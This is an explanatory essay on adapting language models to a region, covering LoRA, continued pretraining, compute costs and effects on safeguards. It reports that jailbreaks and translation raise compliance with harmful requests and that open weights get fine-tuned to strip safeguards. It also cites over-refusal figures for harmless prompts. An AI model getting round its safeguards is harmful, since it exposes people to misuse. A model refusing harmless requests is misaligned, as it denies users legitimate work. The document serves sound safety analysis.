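# Adapting a language model to a new region: fine-tuning, retraining and what happens to the safeguards

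## What does adapting a language model to a region involve, and where are its safeguards?

A government that wants a chatbot to speak its national dialect and follow its national law can adapt someone else's language model or train a new one. A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers adapt a model by changing its weights or the instructions and checks around them. The United Arab Emirates is trying both routes. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. A university in Abu Dhabi has also helped train Jais, a family of Arabic models.

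OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that for most countries, the first route is the only way to get a model near the frontier (among the most capable in existence). OpenAI sells adapted models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

### Language, knowledge and rules about content

Adapting a language model to a region may involve improving its use of the local language, adding local knowledge, or changing the rules about what it will discuss. Announcements often group these changes together, but they affect safeguards differently.

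Improving a model's language can be a fairly small job. According to Albergotti's source at OpenAI, the company can tune a model for a dialect with subtle tweaks that make better use of samples already in its training text. Adaptation can also add local knowledge, as in the pilot version of ChatGPT that OpenAI is running for students in Estonia, which incorporates the local curriculum. Content rules cover what the model must decline or leave out, and the Emirati version may have such restrictions.

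Developers who change a model's content rules intend to change what it refuses, but those who adapt it to a dialect or school curriculum usually do not. If their work changes the refusals, it does so by accident, and perhaps nobody checks for the change.

The division isn't perfectly clean, because applying a rule sometimes requires knowledge. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives the example of a harmful request that a model reliably refuses in English but may comply with once someone translates it and adds a local extremist movement or a slur particular to one community. A model that has never learned what the movement is has little basis for refusing to praise it.

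### How a chatbot acquires abilities and refusals

Language models are trained in stages, and developers can adapt a model to a region at any of them. The figures below come from open projects whose models have 7 to 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Commercial developers mostly don't publish the equivalent details.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Two shorter stages use the same objective, first on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen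 mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has seen few examples of how to answer a user, and its developers have not yet taught it to refuse.

The next stage is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns to produce the answer when given the prompt. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes this stage as the bridge between predicting text and holding a conversation, where the model learns to recognise types of task, stay coherent over several turns and match the user's level of formality. This stage uses far less data than the one before it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) puts the supervised stage of the 7-billion-parameter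 Olmo 3 chat model at about 2.2 million examples.

Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the model from before this stage as a reference. Olmo 3's chat model was trained on about 260,000 such pairs. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a program or a judge model scores them. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

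Refusals come mostly from the late stages of training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which covers the second generation of the Swiss models, reports that only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the supervised stage, under half a percent, were refusal-style safety samples. The team then tested the models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after the alignment stages, while the 70-billion-parameter model went from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the rise came with DPO. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so 81.5% overstates the error, but the jump shows that much of a model's caution can come from a comparatively small amount of training near the end.

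Refusal behaviour is the pattern of which requests a model declines and which it answers. A model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. The compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Testers also need to measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses every request has a compliance rate of zero but is useless.

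Both numbers depend on how somebody asks and in what language. The released 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 answered 1.3% of harmful requests put to it directly, and 31.5% when Xu and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts that people had written to get around refusals. Training therefore makes refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it. Neuwinger and colleagues translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages. Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters complied with none of the English originals and 13.7% of the translations, while Meta's Llama 3.3 complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). A region therefore can't infer from English results how reliably a model refuses in the regional language, where its refusals may already be weak before adaptation.

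### Where regional adaptation can enter

The methods below run roughly from the lightest intervention to the heaviest. The last column applies when the work begins from a finished, safety-trained model.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What changes in the weights | Position of the starting model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | A text that precedes every conversation | Nothing | Still in the weights, though instructions can steer them |
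| LoRA | Training data of any kind listed below | Small added matrices; the original weights stay fixed | Exposed |
| Instruction fine-tuning | Prompts and answers in the regional language | Existing weights | Exposed |
| Continued pretraining | Raw regional text | Existing weights | Exposed |
| Continued pretraining, then new post-training | Raw text, then instructions and preference pairs | Existing weights, in several stages | Exposed, then taught again if the new data covers them |
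| Training from scratch | All the data for every stage | All of them, starting from random numbers | None to inherit |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, sits a little awkwardly in this list, since it is a way of training and does not prescribe the data. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it to avoid storing a complete new copy of a huge model for every task. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one of them, $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it: $B$, with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The adapted model then uses

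$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Multiplying the two thin matrices gives a correction the same size as $W$, which is scaled by $\alpha/r$ and added to $W$. The rank $r$ is a small number that limits how complicated the correction can be, and the constant $\alpha$ sets its strength. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at the first step of training.

Because of their shapes, $A$ and $B$ hold far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with $r = 16$, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. For GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on their tests, which measured performance on particular tasks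 and did not cover refusals.

One small regional project, *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025), used LoRA at every stage. Its developers used a large adapter ($r = 512$, $\alpha = 1024$) for continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning, then merged it into the model. Next, they trained a thin adapter ($r = 12$, $\alpha = 24$) on preference pairs that favour pure Traditional Chinese over answers that mix in other languages. The scaling factor is 2 for both adapters, but the thin one can alter the model far less. The developers chose the thin adapter to steer preferences without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training.

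Instruction fine-tuning needs examples that people must write, translate or check. *Pragyaan* (2025), a dataset project for ten Indian languages, has 22,500 instruction examples and 100,000 preference examples. Safety and cultural grounding are among the aims of the preference set. Both sets are small compared with any pretraining corpus, and instruction data like this mainly shapes how a model uses what it has already learned.

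Continued pretraining teaches a model more of the language itself. The Tibetan project in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) trained an existing model with next-token prediction on a single pass over Tibetan news, literature and religious texts, then trained it on instructions. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a longer process for Slovene, with three stages that begin with parallel alignment. Its developers scanned Slovene PDFs to get enough text. The amount of training varies widely. Apertus 1.5 8B went through 4 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, more than a quarter of the amount originally used to train its predecessor, though the main purpose was to add images and audio.

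Where an adapted model's safeguards come from depends largely on which version of the model the work starts from. The Hindi project in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) started from a pretrained model already adapted to Hindi, then trained it with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a mixture of English data and selected translations. A pretrained model like this has no finished set of refusals to lose, so the final model's refusals depend heavily on the new post-training. A team that starts from a finished chatbot instead inherits refusals it did not design and may damage them.

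Training from scratch gives the developer control of everything, including the vocabulary of tokens, which in most models favours English. In *Jais 2*, the Jais Team (2026) built a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens around Arabic and trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic, plus 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code. The team then used continued pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training, the same sequence a developer adapting an existing model would follow. Training from scratch still requires safety work, and the Jais developers had to do all of it themselves, through data preparation, supervised fine-tuning and system instructions. The university and the company Inception42 have since developed Jais 3, as Arafa (2026) reported in *Talking your language*.

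### Fine-tuning rarely adds layers

A language model passes text through a sequence of blocks called layers; the larger Jais 2 model has 68. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights inside the layers but not the number of layers. Apertus 1.5, for example, went through continued pretraining, two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training on an unchanged architecture. Albergotti writes that OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets but "adds new layers" through post-training. That is a fair figure of speech for further rounds of training, but it misdescribes most post-training if taken literally.

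In another technique, developers insert small "adapter" layers between the existing ones and train only those. This slows the model because it must compute the extra layers in sequence. In one of the tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 ran 21 to 30 percent slower with adapters when it handled one short input at a time. LoRA avoids this slowdown by placing its matrices alongside the existing weights, and a developer can add them to $W$ before release, which leaves the model the same size as before.

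Adapting a model to a region can also change its refusals, although the picture of added layers suggests that the original model stays intact underneath. Ordinary fine-tuning for a dialect can change the same weights that produce the refusals. LoRA keeps the original weights and adds a correction, which a developer can subtract to get the old model back. But users talk to the model with the correction applied, and the correction can change whether it refuses as well as how it answers.

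### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Trained refusals are one safeguard among several. Most of the others, including system instructions and usage rules, are outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists filters that screen prompts and answers, monitors that check accounts for signs of misuse, and human oversight. It suggests that developers may need to combine several safeguards, such as safety training, input filters, output filters and content monitors, because each one sometimes fails. G42's safety framework, which the report summarises, includes real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and access controls at the second of its four risk levels.

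Training can erode only the safeguards that are in the model's weights. If a regional version of a chatbot runs on the original developer's servers behind the original filters, fine-tuning doesn't change how those filters work.

The filters may still have been weak in the regional language already. The usual kind of filter is a guard model, a classifier trained on examples to label text as safe or unsafe. If those examples were mostly in English, its performance in Emirati Arabic is uncertain. Neuwinger and colleagues tested chatbots without filters, so their results do not settle the question. Adapting the model can also make harmful text harder to filter, because a model that writes fluent dialect can produce such text in a form that was rare in the filter's training examples.

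A developer has less control over a model once people can download it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that anyone can run and modify published weights without the developer's oversight, and people have already fine-tuned many such models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer's filters and account monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies. Usage rules still apply, but they depend on users keeping their word. Apertus 1.5, for example, has a download page that records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. A ministry that builds on downloaded weights therefore has to supply its own filters, in its own language, and staff to monitor them.

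Developers of open models increasingly plan for refusals to fail. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned versions of its open-weight release for harm in biology and cybersecurity, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. The Apertus team removed the refusals from copies of its release candidates and tested those copies. Xu and colleagues state that their models' limited capability is the main defence against malicious misuse, and that alignment is secondary.

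Like refusal training, filtering the pretraining text is a safeguard that shapes the model's weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filter out dangerous material so that the model never learns it. Refusal training typically leaves such knowledge in place and teaches the model not to use it, so a little further training can bring it back out. Filtering should therefore survive a regional adaptation better, provided that whoever gathers the new regional text filters it too.

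## How much does fine-tuning save compared with training from scratch?

Adapting an existing model can take anywhere from less than a millionth to more than a quarter of the computation used to train it, depending almost entirely on how much text the developer trains on. The cost is only loosely tied to the amount of computation, because some large expenses, such as collecting local text and testing the result for safety, don't shrink when the training run does.

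### Counting the operations

Developers estimate the size of a training run with a short formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations (often called FLOPs), $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. To predict the next token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which accounts for 2 of the 6. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which accounts for the other 4. The formula ignores a smaller amount of arithmetic that grows with the length of the documents. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ should count only the parameters in use.

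Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

These are the dimensions of the larger Swiss model, and the team's more detailed estimate in *Apertus* is close, at $6.74 \times 10^{24}$. If a developer then continues pretraining the finished model on 10 billion tokens of local text, $N$ stays the same and $D$ is 1,500 times smaller, so the job takes $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Instruction fine-tuning on 2 million tokens takes $8.4 \times 10^{17}$, about one seven-millionth of the original run.

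LoRA hardly changes this. The frozen weights are still used in every prediction, and the program skips only the calculation of their updates, so the factor of 6 falls to a little more than 4. LoRA mainly saves memory and storage.

The Swiss run used about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour), or roughly $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations per GPU-hour. At that rate, the continued pretraining above would take about 3,700 GPU-hours and the instruction fine-tuning less than one. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the Swiss run would cost about $12 million, the continued pretraining about $7,400 and the instruction fine-tuning less than $2. Small jobs use the hardware less efficiently, and hardly anyone gets the settings right first time, so a real project might spend ten times as much on the two smaller jobs. Even then, they would together cost less than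 1% as much as the Swiss run.

Most real regional projects fall in between. The table applies the formula to three of them, using the model sizes and token counts their developers report, and includes the two invented adaptations for comparison.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, from scratch | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Jais 2 70B, from scratch | 70 billion | about 2.2 trillion | $9.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
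| Apertus 1.5 8B, continued pretraining | 8 billion | 4 trillion | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Example: continued pretraining | 70 billion | 10 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Example: instruction fine-tuning | 70 billion | 2 million | $8.4 \times 10^{17}$ |

Continued pretraining can take a lot of compute, as the third row shows. The Apertus 1.5 run used about 45 times as many operations as the ten-billion-token example, even though its model has about a ninth as many parameters. Much of that compute went to images and audio, which a government that only wants better Romansh could skip.

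### What Switzerland paid, and what it got

The Apertus team trained its 70-billion-parameter model on Alps, a public supercomputer among the ten most powerful in the world. The run used 2,048 to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 GPUs over several months. The figure of 6 million GPU-hours leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. *Apertus* estimates that with a working setup the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

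Getting the setup to work took a lot of engineering. Engineers traced one slowdown to a bug in a GPU driver and a series of crashes to a fault in the Linux kernel. They moved files to faster storage, rebuilt part of the software environment and saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, because they expected something to break every few hours. A team that adapts a model on a few dozen GPUs avoids most of this work. A country that trains from scratch needs people who can do this work, and many countries may find them harder to get than the money.

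The Swiss team's results were mixed. Apertus 70B translates between German and Romansh better than Llama 3.3, Meta's general-purpose model of the same size, in all six written varieties that the team tested. But on a test of knowledge about Switzerland, Llama scored 74.3% and Apertus 67.2%. Commercial developers have little reason to care about Romansh, but a big general model picks up local facts anyway. The team also had aims that adapting Llama would not have met, such as following website owners' wishes about training data and publishing a recipe that anyone can inspect.

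### Frontier models cost more than their training runs

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that the largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

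A region that trained a model with $10^{26}$ operations using public methods would probably end up with a weaker model than Claude. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and companies don't publish their best ones. The amount of compute seems within reach of a rich state, since $10^{26}$ operations is only about 15 times what Apertus 70B took.

A region training a model from scratch would also have to pay for more than the final training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. These figures cover the whole company rather than a single model, but they give a sense of the kind of organisation a region would be trying to match.

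Adapting a frontier model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, although the exact ratio is a guess because companies don't disclose parameter counts. Nesov guesses that one recent line of Claude models uses about 450 billion parameters per token. If that is right, continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens would take $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or about 1/3,700 of $10^{26}$. The region would pay whatever the developer charges, and the developer would have to agree to do the work.

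### When does starting over give a better model?

A region with a large budget might still do better by training from scratch, if that would produce a better model than fine-tuning with the same amount of computation. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of a study of 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

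They first trained a multilingual model on text in 420 languages, for 1 trillion tokens according to the appendix. The main text gives 1 billion, which must be a mistake, since so little training could hardly have produced the head start they found. English made up 5% of the mixture and each of the other languages in the comparison 1.4%, so the model was trained on about 14 billion tokens in each of those other languages.

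Longpre and colleagues then compared the two approaches in each of eight languages. They trained one 2-billion-parameter model on a single language, starting from the multilingual checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and another of the same size on the same language, starting from random weights. The adapted model had lower loss at first, but the model trained from scratch caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and had lower loss from then on. This happened even though the comparison favored the adapted model by leaving out the compute used to train the checkpoint. They don't explain the result.

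They also fitted a formula for the computation at which the two routes draw level, given the number of parameters. Unfortunately, Longpre and colleagues print it with two different coefficients. The main text has

$$C = 1{,}113{,}708 \times N^{1.65}$$

The formula appears with two different coefficients, one in a version with a stray "log" in front of the $C$ and the other, 10,283,128, in the caption of the accompanying graph. The smaller coefficient is the one to use because it fits the observed range of token counts. For $N = 2 \times 10^9$, it gives $C \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21}$, and dividing by $6N$ gives about 206 billion tokens, comfortably inside that range. The larger coefficient gives 1.9 trillion tokens, far outside it.

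With that coefficient, the crossover comes at about 510 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion for one with 70 billion. The second figure is only a rough indication, because it applies the formula to a model almost nine times larger than any in the study. Still, the advantage of fine-tuning seems to last longer for bigger models.

### Most languages run out of text first

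Many regions can't reach the crossover, however much computing power they have, because it takes 144 to 283 billion tokens, all in the regional language. Arabic has enough text, since the Jais team gathered more than 600 billion tokens. But in the web collection that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as much text as English.

A developer can train on the same text several times, but each pass teaches the model less. Longpre and colleagues model this by replacing the number of tokens seen, $D$, with a smaller effective number once training has gone through all $U$ distinct tokens:

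$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how fast repeated text loses its value. However long training continues, the text is never worth more than $U(1 + 1/\lambda)$ tokens. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, a corpus could be worth at most three times its length. The crossover formula ignores repetition, so it makes training from scratch look better than it is for any language with little text.

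Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada, in *M³ Scaling Law*, studied how a developer who does train from scratch should handle a shortage of local-language text. They trained models on Japanese, Indonesian and Swahili, with English as the plentiful language, and varied the amount of text, the number of repetitions and the order. With plenty of local text, training on that language alone worked best. Below a threshold that depends on the computing budget, the best approach had two stages, with a larger share of the local language in the second. Mixing the languages in constant proportion was never the best choice in their experiments.

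The order of the training text matters. Suppose a tenth of it is Japanese. By the fitted formula, spreading the Japanese evenly through training gives a loss about 26.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, all Japanese. Saving the Japanese for a final stage that contains nothing else reduces the penalty to about 10.5%.

This recipe closely resembles continued pretraining. A region that has little text and trains from scratch does best by first training a model mainly on text from elsewhere and then specialising it. Models like that first one have already been published, so paying to train another makes sense only if the region wants control over what goes into it.

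Akimoto and colleagues also note that the comparison in *ATLAS* covers only one kind of continued pretraining, on a single language and starting from one fixed multilingual model. A developer who tuned the second stage, for instance by mixing in some of the original data, might well delay the crossover.

### A stronger starting model changes the comparison

The starting checkpoint in *ATLAS* was weak by the standards of 2026. It had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A frontier model trained with around $10^{26}$ operations has had about 8,000 times as much compute, along with better data and algorithms. Its developer has already paid for that training, so the region gets the benefit for the price of access.

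The two models compared were also the same size. In practice, a region chooses between adapting a very large model that somebody else trained and training whatever model it can afford, which will usually be much smaller. Nobody has published an equivalent comparison for that case. My guess is that the model trained from scratch would not overtake the adapted one at any budget a regional government would consider, but that guess would be wrong for a language that barely appeared in the larger model's training data.

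Loss is also a narrow measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss reflects how well a raw pretrained model compresses text and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A model trained only on Swahili web pages could predict them very well and still be useless for chemistry homework.

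### Sharing a model between languages

Several countries could split the bill for a new model that serves all their languages. Extra languages compete for room in the weights, but they also teach the model things that carry over from one to another. Longpre and colleagues put both effects into one formula for the loss in each language, where $K$ is the number of languages and $D_t$ the number of tokens in each:

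$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. A model that covers more languages needs to be larger, because the exponent on the first $K$ is positive, but it needs slightly less text in each language, because the exponent on the second is negative.

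To serve four times as many languages without making any of them worse, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. Together these require about 3.8 times the computation, so training a joint model takes almost as much computation as training four separate ones. Because the joint model is larger, each answer also takes more computation. However, each language needs 32% less text, which may matter more for a small language than the cost of computing.

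The choice of partner languages also matters. Languages that share a script helped each other more, on average, than languages that don't, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. These results assume equal amounts of text in every language, which real coalitions rarely have.

### The case for using local data earlier

Regional projects usually save their local data for fine-tuning, since the general model already exists. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* that this wastes scarce data. They work with DatologyAI, a company whose business is preparing training data, so they have a financial interest in the answer.

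The researchers took three specialist collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They pretrained some 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text and used the specialist data only in fine-tuning. For others, they mixed the specialist data into pretraining from the beginning, at up to 5% of the tokens, and then fine-tuned on it as usual. Early mixing gave lower loss in all three fields, and the mixed models matched the best result of the others with 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing even beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it.

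The explanation seems to be overfitting, which means memorising the training examples instead of learning what they have in common. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on specialist data, and its loss on unseen specialist text began to rise after about five passes. When the same data was a small part of a varied pretraining mix, the model could train on it for 33 passes without this problem. A model pretrained this way then needed less fine-tuning, so it also forgot less of its general knowledge. Adding general text during fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two approaches but didn't eliminate it.

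One of their experiments resembles a regional adaptation. They trained very small models, with 160 million parameters, to translate from English to Japanese, and varied how much Japanese the pretraining text contained. When Japanese made up 10% of that text, including the translation examples early lowered the final loss by about 2%. When it made up 0.1%, the gain was about 5%. Early data therefore helps most when the original developer included little text in the language.

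Early mixing made the model worse in the longer runs when there were only 3 or 30 million tokens of specialist text, because the same passages were repeated too often. Holding the 30-million-token set back until the last tenth of pretraining worked better. Even with 300 million tokens, the best share of specialist text fell from 10% in runs under about 30 billion tokens to 2% in runs beyond about 240 billion.

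Pretraining a specialised 1-billion-parameter model costs more than fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. Baek and colleagues estimate that it pays for itself after about 1 trillion tokens of use. A million people who each use 1,000 tokens a day would reach that total in under three years, which is quite plausible for a national chatbot.

The comparison favours pretraining more than a realistic one would, though, because the paper's 3-billion-parameter model was trained on only 200 billion tokens, while the open models a developer can download today have been trained on trillions. The paper gives good reason to mix in local data early if somebody is going to pretrain a model anyway, but much less reason for a ministry to start pretraining in order to do so. A ministry willing to share its archives could get some of the same benefit by giving them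 to the developers of general models before their next pretraining run.

### Bills that the formula leaves out

Local data costs money whether a model is fine-tuned or trained from scratch, and instruction examples are especially expensive because of the labour. At ten minutes per example, a set the size of Pragyaan, which has 22,500, would take 3,750 hours of skilled work. The ten-billion-token example uses about the same number of GPU-hours, but skilled work costs much more per hour.

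Inefficient tokenisation adds computation for as long as the model is in use. Suppose a vocabulary built mainly for English splits a sentence in the regional language into twice as many tokens as a local vocabulary would. Ten billion tokens of training text then contain half as many sentences, every answer takes twice the computation, and the longest document the model can handle is half as long. A developer who adapts a model has to keep the old vocabulary or extend it, and extending it requires more training.

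Safety testing hardly gets cheaper when the training does. A $2 fine-tuning job can change what a model refuses, and checking for this takes the same prompts, native speakers and judgement as it would after a $12 million run. Even well-equipped teams struggle to pay for this in every language. The Swiss models trained on text in 1,811 languages, but the multilingual safety benchmark reported in *Apertus* covers 12. The team did some further tests by hand and acknowledges that it did not cover all its languages. For a small adaptation, proper testing could easily be the largest item in the budget and therefore the most tempting to cut.

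The region has to pay for testing again whenever the starting model changes. LoRA matrices are trained to work with a particular model's weights, so they generally can't be moved to a new model, and neither can the results of continued pretraining. The local text and instruction examples can be reused, and the computation is cheap enough to repeat. The safety results can't be reused, because the new model may refuse different things before adaptation and lose different refusals during adaptation. A model trained from scratch also goes out of date, but its owner decides when to replace it, while a region that rents a frontier model may have to retest whenever the developer changes the model.

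## What does further pretraining on local text do to abilities and refusals?

Many languages have a fair amount of written text but almost no examples of a user talking to a helpful assistant. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Aya Dataset, a public multilingual collection, has only 472 manually annotated instruction examples in Burmese. Basque had no public instruction set when Sainz, Perez and colleagues set out to build a Basque chatbot in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), but they had 4.3 million Basque documents, including news, Wikipedia articles and web pages.

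Machine translation is the obvious way to fill the gap, but the results are uneven. Sainz and colleagues had a model translate English instructions into Basque. The quality was generally high, but a request to translate a sentence into English became a request to translate it into Basque.

So developers often resort to continued pretraining on raw text, and some apply it directly to a finished chatbot. One reason is that some companies publish only the chat version of a model. Another is that this can give better results than starting from a pretrained model, as it did with an English chatbot in the Basque project.

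### What raw text lacks

A chat program wraps each message in a template before passing it to the model. Special tokens in the template mark where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or the system instructions. During post-training, the model learns to produce a helpful answer or a refusal after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. News articles have no such markers, so developers usually leave the template out during continued pretraining and use it again when people use the model.

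During that training, the model only practises continuing documents, and on a web page the text after a question may be another question or an advertisement. The loss doesn't measure whether the model can still hold a conversation or decline a request. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a project on Portuguese drilling reports, gives this mismatch as the reason raw text may interfere with instruction following. This can happen even if the text contains nothing harmful. Repair methods such as ElChat and chat vectors are meant to restore the lost behaviours afterwards.

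### Five languages and two sizes of model

The fullest measurements come from Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They started from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and trained separate copies on Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, using 200 million tokens of raw text for each language. English makes up 43.8% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, while Nepali makes up 0.05% and Igbo 0.0007%. These training runs are small. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, took less than ten hours for a 7-billion-parameter copy.

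The table gives averages over the five languages, before and after full fine-tuning. Higher is better throughout.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, in English | 0.851 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.737 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), in English | 0.675 | 0.456 | 0.763 | 0.448 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), in English | 0.796 | 0.608 | 0.853 | 0.740 |
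| Translation from English into the new language (out of 100) | 20.1 | 30.7 | 22.4 | 33.6 |
| Reading comprehension in the new language | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.374 | 0.492 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) in the new language | 0.304 | 0.325 | 0.329 | 0.361 |

IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a limit on length. The smaller model lost about a third of its score and the larger one 41%. The smaller model's success rate on coding problems fell by half. Safety held up much better than instruction following, with scores falling by 6% and 10%.

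The models' abilities improved in return, but only modestly. The score of 0.393 is still poor, because guessing among the four options on the reading and knowledge tests gets 0.25. The smaller model's score for translation into Amharic more than doubled, from 5.1 to 12.1, but 12.1 is very low on a scale of 100.

The safety score averages several tests from the Tülu 3 evaluation suite. It isn't a compliance rate and doesn't show which kinds of request the adapted models began to answer. The average also hides large differences between languages. The larger model's score fell to 0.657 after training on Hausa but only to 0.792 after Amharic, although the two languages have equal shares of Common Crawl. Among the smaller models, training on Nepali lowered the score most and training on Igbo lowered it least. Nepali is the best represented of the five languages online, so a language's rarity doesn't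 seem to predict the harm.

### Freezing the weights that English conversation uses

The same paper introduces Source-Shielded Updates, or SSU, which decides before training begins which weights must not change. It works in four steps.

1. The developer runs 500 examples of English instruction data through the chatbot and scores every weight. The score for the weight $\theta_{ij}$, in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix, is
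$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$
where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures how strongly the examples activate input $j$. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is often active.
2. The developer adds up the scores in each column, $S_j = \sum_i s_{ij}$, and ranks the columns of each matrix.
3. The top half of the columns are frozen, so training can't alter them.
4. The remaining weights train on the raw local text as usual.

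The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back are exempt, so all of their weights can change. The scoring takes about 95 seconds for the smaller model.

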